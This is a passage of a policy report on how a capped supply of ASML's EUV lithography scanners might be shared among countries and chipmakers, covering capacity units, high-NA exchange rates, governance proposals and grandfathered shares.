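# Dividing a capped supply of EUV lithography scanners among countries and chipmakers

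## EUV scanners, who buys them, and proposals to cap them

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers need EUV scanners to make the most advanced processors, including those that train and run AI systems, and increasingly to make memory chips. One company, ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes every EUV scanner.

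Because ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners, restricting their supply is an attractive option for anyone who wants to slow the growth of AI computing power. A delivery cap, meaning a limit on how many new EUV scanners ASML may deliver in a year, would hold back the expansion of chip factories (fabs) and, after a lag, the output of AI chips. It would not affect scanners already installed in fabs. No government has adopted such a cap. If governments set one below demand, someone would have to decide which countries and companies went without.

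### What the machines do

Lithography puts the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer. The scanner shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics project a shrunken image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wafer then goes for etching and other treatment before it returns for its next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers. Making the light is the hard part. In an EUV machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors where an older scanner would use lenses.

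What chipmakers get for this trouble is resolution. In a dense set of parallel lines, the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines of the previous type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum of about 36 nanometres. EUV scanners come in two generations. The low-NA machines have an NA of 0.33 and a minimum of about 10 nanometres, while the high-NA machines have larger optics, an NA of 0.55 and a minimum of about 6 nanometres. In production, chipmakers work somewhat above these minimums.

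Chipmakers can print finer lines than one exposure allows by splitting the pattern over several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure adds process steps, cost and chances of misaligned layers. The need for EUV is therefore partly economic, because older machines can print some very fine patterns, but beyond a certain point few firms could sell the resulting chips at a profit.

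The same reasoning applies to the two generations of EUV scanner, low-NA and high-NA. ASML (2026) told investors in April that high-NA machines should print logic patterns with a pitch of 18 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 9, which is slightly finer than a low-NA machine can print in one exposure. By then its customers had shown cases in which one high-NA exposure replaced three or four low-NA ones. But a high-NA machine costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). ASML sold only two in the first quarter of 2026 and one in the second, so for the next few years a cap on EUV scanners would mostly limit low-NA machines.

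Two kinds of chip, logic and DRAM, depend on EUV scanners. Logic chips do the computing. Makers of AI accelerators order theirs on the processes labelled 5, 4 and 3 nanometres, and the 2-nanometre process is now growing fast. These labels are trade names and do not measure any part of the chip. DRAM is the working memory of computers, and it is also stacked to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to an accelerator. DRAM makers adopted EUV later than logic makers but are now moving to it quickly, because a single EUV exposure has become cheaper than several DUV ones and each new DRAM generation has more layers that need EUV. A cap would therefore limit the supply of both logic and memory for AI accelerators, and of the phone and laptop chips made on the same machines.

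### Output and orders

ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 counts 535 systems of all kinds, many of them not EUV scanners. For EUV alone, AI CERTs, a certification company and not an ideal source, gives 48. Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* describes 80 machines as 66% more than ASML sold in 2025, which also implies about 48. That figure probably includes a few high-NA machines, as ASML booked revenue for two in the last quarter of that year, so comparing it with later low-NA figures is slightly inexact.

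ASML has raised its plans every few months since then. In April 2026 it expected to build at least 60 low-NA scanners that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 in 2026, planned to add about 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told analysts that these increases would bring the totals to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to StatementDog's call transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The newer models also work faster, so wafer capacity grows by more than the number of machines.

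| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 (probably with a few high-NA) | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study in July 2026; ASML now wants more |

All of this growth fits into ASML's existing buildings. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* describes how ASML plans to do this by shortening testing, using clean-room space that used to serve research, and working with suppliers on their bottlenecks. Because output responds to demand within a year or two, a cap defined as a percentage of ASML's planned output would rise whenever ASML raised its plans.

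Demand has risen even faster. In April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*. In July he still thought the planned capacity would meet demand, but warned that customers kept revising their numbers. By October he was saying that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that ASML was therefore looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

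ASML has not disclosed how large the gap between supply and demand is. The shortage may be exaggerated, since a seller has an interest in describing demand as strong, and buyers who fear a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. But customers are committing to purchases two years ahead and could lose money if they are wrong, so the shortage is probably at least partly real.

Capping deliveries at the 2026 level of 65 scanners would cut about 20 from the plan for 2027 and about 45 from the figure under study for 2028. Buyers would face a larger shortage than that, since they already want more scanners than the plan provides. A cap of 110 for 2028 might hardly reduce deliveries.

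### How buyers get scanners today

The scanners are already scarce, and ASML already allocates them commercially, through a queue, a price and extensive discussions with each customer.

A buyer secures a machine mainly by ordering early, and delivery takes more than a year. By July 2026 ASML had nearly all the low-NA orders it could fill in 2027 and a significant number for 2028. Dassen told analysts that the company had not seen orders so far ahead in many years. Some customers have since asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030. They can commit this early because their own customers have signed long-term agreements with them. Booking scanners years ahead is riskier for a chipmaker without firm contracts for AI chips, so the spending plans of AI companies already influence, to some extent, the order in which chipmakers receive scanners.

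Outsiders cannot see the queue of orders for EUV scanners. ASML's backlog for all its products was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, but the company has since stopped publishing its bookings, as Heise's *Lithography systems* reported in April 2026. A government that wanted to respect existing orders would have to get the order book from ASML.

ASML uses what Dassen calls value-based pricing, which means it charges according to what a machine is worth to the chipmaker more than what the machine costs ASML. Dassen agreed that the present market gives ASML more room to raise prices than before. Increases take effect slowly because machines on order take so long to deliver, and their timing differs from customer to customer. ASML does not appear to charge a market-clearing price, which would shrink the queue until demand matched supply. So some of the extra profit from scarcity, which economists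 call scarcity rent, must already be going to the chipmakers in the queue, and a cap would increase it.

Delivery also depends on whether the buyer's building is ready. A scanner has to go into a finished cleanroom with power, cooling and vibration control, and ASML's staff have to install it. A chipmaker whose building is late has no use for an early delivery. Several DRAM makers are planning very large new fabs that will open in phases over the coming years, and their scanner deliveries have to match those phases. ASML does not seem to have published a rule for weighing readiness against the date of an order, or for choosing between two customers who are ready at once.

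Customers have also paid to speed up EUV development. Under ASML's Customer Co-Investment Program in 2012, its three largest customers bought shares in the company: Intel took 15%, TSMC of Taiwan 5% and Samsung of South Korea 3%. They also promised about €1.4 billion over five years for research on EUV and on a larger wafer size that the industry later dropped. The shares carried no ordinary voting rights, and ASML said every chipmaker would be able to buy the technology resulting from the research. The investments did not buy priority, since Intel invested by far the most but began using EUV in volume production only in 2023, while Samsung and TSMC did so around 2018 and 2019.

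ASML sent the first high-NA machine to Intel around the end of 2023, for its site in Hillsboro, Oregon, where a photograph in Semafor's *US likely to pressure EU for more curbs on China exports* (2024) shows one. TSMC, Samsung and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix received theirs over the next two years. Intel now uses high-NA in Oregon to print some layers of a commercial laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), although low-NA machines can also print those layers. TSMC and Samsung announced in September 2026 that they would adopt high-NA over the next several years. The order in which firms got these machines mostly reflects how keen each was to adopt an expensive and immature product early, so it is a poor guide to who would come first in a shortage.

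### The main buyers

TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and the American firm Micron buy nearly all EUV scanners. TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic. With so few buyers, any rule for dividing scanners would come close to allocating them to firms by name, and each firm could work out in advance what a proposed formula would give it.

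Memory and logic now each make up about half of ASML's system sales. Memory's share was 51% in the first quarter of 2026 and 49% in the second. These shares are by value and cover all of ASML's machines, and ASML's recent statements do not give the same split for EUV. For 2026, ASML expects its memory sales to grow by more than 75% and its advanced logic sales by more than 25%, with EUV an important part of both.

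Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* gives regional shares for the first quarter of 2026: South Korea 45%, Taiwan 23%, China 19% and the United States 12%. These figures also cover every kind of machine, so they don't show who buys EUV scanners. China's 19% includes no EUV scanners, because export rules bar China from buying them.

These figures narrow down the EUV shares. EUV made up 66% of system sales in that quarter, and other machines made up 34%. China accounted for 19 of those 34 points, and the rest of the world for the remaining 15. If South Korea bought all the machines in those 15 points, then 30 of its 45 points were EUV, or 45% of all EUV sales. If it bought none of them, all 45 points were EUV, or 68%. The same steps give ranges for the others.

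| Region | Share of all ASML system sales, Q1 2026 | Possible share of EUV sales |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 45% | 45–68% |
| Taiwan | 23% | 12–35% |
| United States | 12% | 0–18% |
| China | 19% | none |

The ranges are wide, and the quarter may not be typical. EUV machines are so expensive that a few deliveries can shift a region's share by several points. TrendForce reported that China's share of total system sales fell from 19% to 14% in the following quarter. The shares are also based on where ASML ships each machine, so one sent to a TSMC fab in Arizona counts as an American sale. Even so, the bounds show that South Korea took the largest share of EUV sales in early 2026, ahead of Taiwan on any assumption. Basing a cap's shares on that quarter would favour Korean fabs, while basing them on years before the memory boom would probably favour Taiwan.

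### Proposals to restrict chipmaking

Several authors have proposed limiting chipmaking capacity to control AI. Nobody seems to have published a scheme for dividing EUV scanner deliveries among buyers, though some of the existing proposals come closer to one than others.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) covers quotas in more detail than the other proposals. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could halt very large AI training runs, including a ceiling on the number of high-performance AI chips made worldwide. Countries or blocs, such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would give production quotas to their own chipmakers and coordinate through an international agreement or an alliance of producers. Chipmakers would need licences to produce above set thresholds. A firm that broke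 the rules could lose access to lithography tools, among other penalties. An international body would also track the movements of equipment listed on a register, with EUV scanners in the top tier.

Al Ramiah and colleagues take two existing systems as models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets how much of a controlled drug each manufacturer may produce each year, starting from an estimate of legitimate use. OPEC's member states bargain over how much oil each will pump. The drug agency has legal authority over all the firms it licenses, so a similar regulator could divide a Korean quota between Samsung and SK Hynix. No regulator has authority over both South Korea and Taiwan, so setting their shares would be more like OPEC's bargaining. Al Ramiah and colleagues list factors that could change quotas over time, such as risk assessments, demand, geopolitical stability and stockpiles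 of chips, but they give no formula for countries' initial shares. Estimating legitimate use would also be harder than it is for medicines, because the ceiling is meant to hold AI computing below what the market would buy.

The proposed quotas apply to AI chips rather than scanners. They would immediately restrict existing fabs but would not apply to phone processors. A cap on scanners would limit only the growth of capacity, but it would affect every product made with EUV.

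The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has gone furthest in drafting legal text. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid large training runs and monitor AI chips. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of the equipment that makes AI chips would need the consensus of an Executive Council, which would judge the risk that the receiving country might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. For buyers outside the treaty, the presumption would be denial. The paper treats equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for a few years, while a country that built up a chip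 industry inside the treaty and then withdrew could go on producing chips for much longer.

The draft specifies who would decide on scanner transfers but not how to divide the scanners among buyers. The Council would rule on one transfer at a time, with security as its only stated criterion, and the draft includes no rule for choosing between two trustworthy buyers. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. Since it would act by consensus, either could block a scanner for a fab in South Korea or Taiwan, neither of which would have a seat unless the Council expanded. The Council could also limit total yearly production of AI chips to enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth in approved uses, but the draft sets no national shares of that production.

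The draft treaty's definitions could matter as much as its voting rule. The draft lets members freely transfer equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but the same EUV scanner can print both phone processors and AI accelerators. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definitions to an annex that nobody has written yet. Depending on its wording, the treaty would govern nearly every EUV sale or only sales to fabs that declare AI work.

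David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argues that governments should remove the supply chain altogether by getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment with ways for countries to check on one another. Krueger argues that governments could do this because the essential firms are few and nearly all are in the United States or allied countries, and that consumers would lose little apart from AI itself. With no scanner deliveries to divide, governments would instead have to decide how to distribute compensation. Krueger suggests buying out the companies and paying people who hand in chips, but does not address who would receive the last machines, or whose fab would close first, if the wind-down took several years.

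More technical surveys treat scanner controls as one tool among many. *How to Catch a GPU* includes a rule like MIRI's that presumptively bans transfers of chipmaking equipment outside the regime. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines, along with inspections to check that a fab stays below a maximum number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies equipment restrictions as feasible now and full production controls as feasible in the near term. All three address whether a limit could be enforced, but none proposes how to divide the capped supply.

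The proposal closest to a rule about buyers appeared in the Dutch daily *De Volkskrant* in mid-2026. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to buyers that keep to the rule of law and whose AI work is safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, a chip venture that Elon Musk is planning. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, van Gerven (2026) shares their worry about AI but holds that only international agreements can restrain it. A conduct test would determine which companies may buy scanners, but not the order in which they receive them. If the five main buyers all passed, they would still want more scanners in 2027 than ASML plans to build.

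## Deciding what counts against the cap

The parties have to agree on the unit in which the cap is measured before they can give South Korea or TSMC a percentage of it. Suppose two chipmakers each take delivery of ten low-NA scanners. One gets the older NXE:3600D, which can expose 160 wafers an hour, and the other gets the NXE:3800E, which can now expose 230. Each has half of the machines, but the second has 59% of the capacity. ASML shipped both models in 2026, so real buyers could face this difference. If negotiators settled the shares before the unit, every firm would work out which unit suited it and the argument about shares would start again.

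There are three plausible units: scanners delivered, wafers those scanners can expose per hour, and finished leading-edge wafers leaving the fabs.

### Three possible units

Scanners are the easiest to count. ASML knows where it sends each one, and a government could check its records against customs data and visits to fabs. Hiding one would be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* describes the current high-NA model, the EXE:5200B, as a 150-tonne machine that travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. But a machine count favours whichever buyers get the newest models. It also suits ASML, which could keep increasing its revenue under the cap by making each machine faster. According to StatementDog's transcript, Dassen told analysts that ASML's prices have historically risen closely in line with throughput.

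Wafers per hour measures capacity but needs a careful definition. It counts passes through the scanner, so a wafer that needs EUV light on ten layers counts ten times. It also depends on the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of the coating receives, because a higher dose takes longer to deliver. On its product page for an early model, the NXE:3400B, ASML specifies at least 125 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, with 96 exposures of 26 by 33 millimetres on each wafer. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) lists the same model at 112, presumably at a higher dose. An agreement that gave a speed without test conditions would leave room for a dispute over a tenth of the cap.

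Checking rated speed is harder than counting machines but feasible. An inspector could attend a new scanner's acceptance test or read the results. Governments already regulate throughput in one case, through export restrictions that stop ASML from raising the speed of installed machines in China by more than 1%, according to Tom's Hardware.

A machine's speed depends partly on its configuration, which creates a loophole. Tom's Hardware gives the NXE:3800E an initial speed of 195 wafers an hour, with upgrades to 230. A chipmaker could take delivery at the lower speed, use up less of the cap, and buy the upgrade a year later. Counting each new machine at the highest speed ASML offers for that model would close most of this loophole, though a delivery cap would still not cover upgrades to machines already installed. A capacity unit is roughly neutral between buyers of fast and slow machines.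 It slightly disadvantages firms whose processes need a high dose, probably those printing the finest patterns, because speed they cannot use still counts against their allocation.

Finished leading-edge wafers are the closest of the three to what a cap is meant to limit, the supply of AI chips, but they are also the hardest to check. An inspector would need a fab's production records, which chipmakers guard closely, and a definition of "leading-edge" that did not rest on trade names like "3 nanometres". A limit on finished wafers would also be a production quota, like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for AI chips.

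A cap on finished wafers would also treat memory and logic very differently. An NXE:3800E that runs 80% of the time makes about 1.6 million exposures a year. If, for illustration, a logic process needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer and a DRAM process needs five, the machine supports about 80,000 finished logic wafers a year or 320,000 finished DRAM wafers. A memory maker would use up its quota with a quarter as many scanners as a logic maker with the same quota. SK Hynix and Micron would presumably object and ask for a memory wafer to count for less.

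Wafers per hour looks like the best compromise of the three measures. It removes the largest distortion that comes from counting machines, and inspectors can check it without knowing what a fab makes.

### How far a machine count would drift

The size of that distortion is visible in ASML's own plans. On the July 2026 call, Dassen reminded analysts that the planned 30% increase in low-NA scanners for 2027 only counted "boxes", and that the wafer capacity ASML adds would grow by about 45%, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The gain per machine is therefore

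1.45 / 1.30 ≈ 1.115

or about 11.5% in one year. A cap that held deliveries at 65 machines would still let through 11.5% more capacity in 2027 than in 2026. To hold capacity level, the cap would have to fall to about 58 machines.

Most of this gain comes from phasing out the NXE:3600D. Dassen expected to sell out of it in 2026, apart from perhaps one or two machines, and to build mainly the NXE:3800E in 2027, with a few of its successor, the NXE:3800F. If the 2027 machines average 230 wafers an hour, the 2026 machines must average about 206, which would be consistent with NXE:3600Ds making up around a third of that year's deliveries.

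More such gains are coming. The two oldest speeds in the table below come from van Schoot and colleagues and the rest from Tom's Hardware, except for the NXE:3800E, where the table uses the upgraded speed. The last two columns are calculated from those speeds, with one capacity unit equal to one NXE:3800E.

| Low-NA model | Period | Wafers per hour | Capacity units per machine | Wafers per hour added by 65 machines |
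|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | before 2021 | 112 | 0.49 | 7,280 |
| NXE:3400C | before 2021 | 135 | 0.59 | 8,775 |
| NXE:3600D | from about 2021 | 160 | 0.70 | 10,400 |
| NXE:3800E | from 2024 | 230 | 1.00 | 14,950 |
| NXE:3800F | 2027–2028 | 260 | 1.13 | 16,900 |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | 300 | 1.30 | 19,500 |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | 330 | 1.43 | 21,450 |
| NXE:4600 | 2031 or later | 400 or more | 1.74 or more | 26,000 or more |

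By the early 2030s, 65 machines a year would add about 60% more capacity than the same number in 2026, so holding the yearly addition at its 2026 level would take a cap of about 41 machines. If ASML switches all deliveries to the NXE:3800F in 2028, the NXE:4200G in 2030 and the NXE:4200H in 2032, a constant cap of 65 machines a year would allow roughly 40% more added capacity from 2027 to 2033 than a cap that held yearly added capacity at its 2026 level.

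The future speeds are targets that ASML could miss, though it has recently made them more ambitious. In ASML's first-quarter interview in April 2026, Fouquet raised the specification of the NXE:3800F from 250 to 260 wafers an hour and said low-NA machines would reach 330 by 2031, slightly earlier than the table shows. Speeds might eventually reach 400 to 500, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026).

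Chip output will probably grow more slowly than these scanner speeds. Finer patterns tend to need a higher dose of EUV light, and each new generation of chips needs EUV on more layers, so some of the extra speed goes into making the same number of wafers. A cap set in capacity units would therefore gradually allow fewer finished wafers, even if nobody changed the number.

### What a high-NA scanner is worth

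A capacity unit for low-NA machines needs only a speed. High-NA machines are harder to fit in, because a high-NA exposure can do work that would take several low-NA exposures. The number of low-NA scanners that one high-NA scanner replaces is

exchange rate = (high-NA speed / low-NA speed) × n

where n is the average number of low-NA exposures that each high-NA exposure replaces.

Speed itself depends on the size of the chip. High-NA optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other, where low-NA optics shrink it by four in both. With the industry's standard 6-inch mask, a high-NA exposure therefore covers 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres, which is half the low-NA area. DRAM chips fit easily. The largest processors designed by Nvidia and Google measure about 800 square millimetres, as The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger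 masks* points out, so a high-NA scanner has to stitch each one together from two exposures with different masks. Tom's Hardware gives the EXE:5200B a speed of 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it. Against an NXE:3800E at 230, the formula gives:

| Low-NA exposures replaced (n) | Exchange rate without stitching | Exchange rate with stitching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
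| 3 | 2.28 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 2.35 |

These rates are probably too low, because ASML tests the two kinds of machine at different doses. The speed on ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* page is for a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, while the NXE:3800E's speed assumes 30, according to van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. If exposure took up all of a scanner's time, the higher dose would slow an NXE:3800E from 230 wafers an hour to 138. Moving wafers takes some of the time, so the true speed is between those two figures, and the rates in the table could be up to two-thirds higher. For an agreement, ASML would need to test both machines at the same dose.

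For now, limited reliability is a reason to count a high-NA machine for less against the cap. High-NA machines were available 84% of the time in July 2026, and ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year and eventually 93% (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

The value of n is the biggest uncertainty, and chipmakers' use of high-NA machines so far does not settle it. Intel gets matching yields from both kinds of scanner on the 18A layers where it uses high-NA, but ASML's announcement does not include how many low-NA exposures each high-NA exposure replaced. If each replaced only one, a high-NA machine on those layers is worth about three-quarters of a low-NA machine. Intel's volumes don't settle it either, because the more than one million wafers it had put through its high-NA machines by September, according to Intel and ASML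 (2026), include tests and research. All high-NA machines worldwide had made about 1.35 million exposures by mid-July, fewer than a single NXE:3800E could make in a year of continuous running.

In May 2026 Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* reported that TSMC considered high-NA machines too expensive. TSMC plans to do without them for its next two processes, A16 and A14. Tom's Hardware puts an EXE:5200B at about $380 million and an NXE:3800E at about $180 million, a ratio of 2.1. On scanner cost alone, high-NA pays off when n is above 2.1 / 0.76, or about 2.8. Correcting fully for dose would lower that threshold to about 1.7. Double patterning, where n is 2, falls between these figures. This is consistent with an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, that low-NA double patterning may still be cheaper.

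A cap on the number of machines would change that calculation. If allowances rather than money limited its purchases, a chipmaker would want high-NA scanners as soon as each did more work than a low-NA one, which at the published speeds happens when n passes 1.3. A scanner would pass that threshold if a quarter of its exposures each replaced three low-NA exposures and the rest each replaced one. TSMC would have a reason to adopt high-NA earlier, and Intel, which has the most experience with these machines, would gain an advantage. ASML would sell more of its most expensive product.

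The exchange rate hardly matters for now, since ASML expected to sell only four or five high-NA machines in 2026, but it could matter by 2028. Samsung plans to use high-NA for volume production of DRAM by then, as it announced with ASML (2026) in September, and SK Hynix has the same target. In early 2024 ASML planned to deliver 20 high-NA machines a year by 2028. Those 20 would use about 15 units of the cap at a rate of 0.76 and about 46 at a rate of 2.28. The difference of roughly 30 units is nearly half of a 65-unit cap.

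TSMC intends to start high-volume production with high-NA scanners in 2030, according to its joint announcement with ASML (2026). The two companies also want the industry to move to 12-inch masks, which would let high-NA scanners print the largest chips without stitching. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, expects the larger masks to raise high-NA productivity by 40%, though it is unclear whether the baseline is the speed with or without stitching.

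Low-NA machines will also be faster by then. ASML's high-NA model for 2032 and 2033 should expose 210 wafers an hour without stitching and 180 with it, against 330 for the low-NA model of the same years. With 6-inch masks and n equal to 1, the exchange rate would fall to 0.64, or 0.55 for stitched chips. A 40% gain from the larger mask would bring it to between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the starting point. So the larger mask might only keep the rate for small chips near its present level, but it would clearly raise the rate for the largest AI processors. A fixed rate in a treaty would be out of date within a few years, so it would be better to write in the formula and update the speeds annually.

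Someone would still have to choose n. Letting each firm declare it layer by layer would be most accurate, but firms would have a reason to understate it, and the evidence would be among their most valuable secrets. A single rate for everyone is simple but would probably favour memory makers, whose chips need no stitching. Separate rates for memory and logic seem a reasonable compromise. ASML works with its customers on these processes and could supply averages without naming firms, but it has a commercial interest in a low rate, which would leave more room under the cap for its most expensive machines.

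### Replacements, research machines, used scanners and unused allowances

Nobody seems to have published rules for these cases, so the choices have to rest mainly on the purpose of a delivery cap, which is to slow the growth of capacity.

On that view, replacing a worn-out scanner with an equal one should not count against the cap, since it adds no capacity. Counting it would shrink a fab every time a machine failed. But chipmakers rarely retire scanners. ASML says almost every lithography system it has ever shipped is still in use, according to Belegger.nl's *ASML ASML 2019*, a forum copy of the company's product pages. Exempting replacements would therefore mostly help firms that wanted to swap slow machines for fast ones. Replacing an NXE:3400B with an NXE:3800E doubles the capacity.

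In capacity units, the firm gets 0.49 back for the old machine and needs 1 for the new one, so it needs an allowance for the remaining 0.51. An inspector would have to confirm that the old scanner had been scrapped or returned to ASML for parts, because otherwise it could keep running elsewhere. A fab that lost machines in a fire or an earthquake could replace their capacity without waiting for the next year's allowances.

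Research machines have a good claim to an exemption when the holder sells no chips. Imec, a research institute in Belgium, develops processes that many chipmakers use, and it has secured its own EXE:5200 scanner. Counting that machine against the cap would make imec compete for scanners with the firms it serves. The case is weaker for research machines that belong to chipmakers. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that of the first five high-NA scanners, all research models, two went to Intel, one each to TSMC and Samsung, and one to a laboratory that ASML runs with imec. Intel has since moved from research to commercial production with high-NA scanners in Oregon, so a "research" label on a chipmaker's scanner can evidently become inaccurate within a couple of years.

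The exemption should therefore depend on who holds the machine. A chipmaker's scanner would count fully against the cap on delivery, or perhaps partly on delivery and fully once it printed a wafer for sale, though the second rule would require inspectors inside the fab. ASML's own prototypes would count only if ASML later delivered them to a customer.

Second-hand sales move capacity between firms and countries, so if the cap had national or company shares, unrestricted resale would slowly undo those shares. The case for leaving these sales out is that they add nothing to the world's capacity. A simple remedy is to require the buyer to use allowances for the scanner's capacity, with the same number returned to the seller, so that the total stays the same. If ASML made the scanner faster while refurbishing it for resale, the buyer would also need allowances for the added capacity. This would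 reduce the profit owners could make by selling old scanners, which any cap would make more valuable.

A firm could be allowed to move scanners freely between its own fabs in the same country, as long as it notifies the regulator. A move across a border matters only if countries have shares of the cap. In that case, the regulator could treat the move like a resale, with the allowance following the machine. Firms are unlikely to move scanners just to exploit the rules, because dismantling and rebuilding them takes so long.

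Construction delays are the argument for letting chipmakers carry over unused allowances. A chipmaker whose cleanroom is six months late cannot install a scanner, but if its allowance lapsed in December, it might accept delivery anyway and leave the machine in its crates. However, carryover could allow a surge in deliveries. If buyers left a fifth of a 65-unit cap unused for three years and saved it all, they could take 104 units in the fourth, close to the 110 machines that ASML was studying for 2028. A large firm could also save allowances to keep scanners from its rivals.

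Letting firms with a confirmed order carry over up to perhaps 10% of their allowances for one year would cover most delays in fab construction, and firms with longer delays could sell their allowances if the scheme permitted trading. Carry-over is another reason not to count allowances in machines. A firm that saved a one-machine allowance from 2027 to 2028 might get an NXE:3800F instead of an NXE:3800E, and so gain 13% in capacity by waiting.

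## Shares based on existing fabs and open orders

Once the parties have agreed on a capacity unit, the simplest way to divide the cap is to follow what buyers already have. Grandfathering means giving out allowances free, in proportion to past holdings or past activity. The regulator chooses a baseline period and something to measure in it, such as installed scanners or signed orders, and then calculates

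buyer's allowances = cap × (buyer's total in the baseline / all buyers' total in the baseline)

A chipmaker with 20% of the baseline would receive 13 units of a 65-unit cap every year. It would still buy the scanners from ASML, but it would pay nothing for the right to receive them. The regulator also has to decide whether to fix the shares or update them as newer figures come in.

### Which measure favours whom

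TSMC adopted EUV early and bought heavily, so measures that count older purchases favour it. It had 42% of the world's EUV scanners in 2019, 50% in 2020 and 56% by 2023, according to Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. The only figures for later years are rough estimates in 3DTested's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, which puts TSMC's total at 130 scanners in mid-2024 and, more recently, about 200. If 130 scanners were 56% of the world total, that total was about 230. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 44 EUV scanners sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of which were high-NA. With about 65 more due in 2026, the world total should reach 370 to 390 by the end of that year, and TSMC's 200 would be slightly more than half.

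TSMC's share is even larger when measured by wafer output instead of machine count. In 2020 the company estimated that it had about half of all active EUV machines but had made about 60% of all EUV wafers (Cutress, *TSMC*, 2020). A year later it still had half the machines, but its share of the wafers had risen to 65%, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* (2021). These figures come from TSMC's own presentations, and TSMC presumably had to estimate its rivals' output, so a regulator would need to check them.

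Recent deliveries and orders are better for memory makers, although the change came late. Memory's share of ASML's system sales fell from 39% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, then rose to 51% in the first quarter of 2026. Orders shifted toward memory earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, memory makers placed €7.4 billion of ASML's €13.2 billion in new orders, though they still had only 40% of the total backlog, Heise reported. South Korea was again the largest market for new machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장*.

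| Measure | Period | TSMC | Memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV wafer output | reported in 2021 | 65% | at most 35% |
| Installed EUV scanners | 2023 | 56% | at most 44% |
| Deliveries | 2025 | at most 66% | 34% |
| Deliveries | first quarter of 2026 | at most 49% | 51% |
| Signed orders, whole backlog | end of 2025 | at most 60% | 40% |
| Signed orders, new in the quarter | last quarter of 2025 | at most 44% | 56% |

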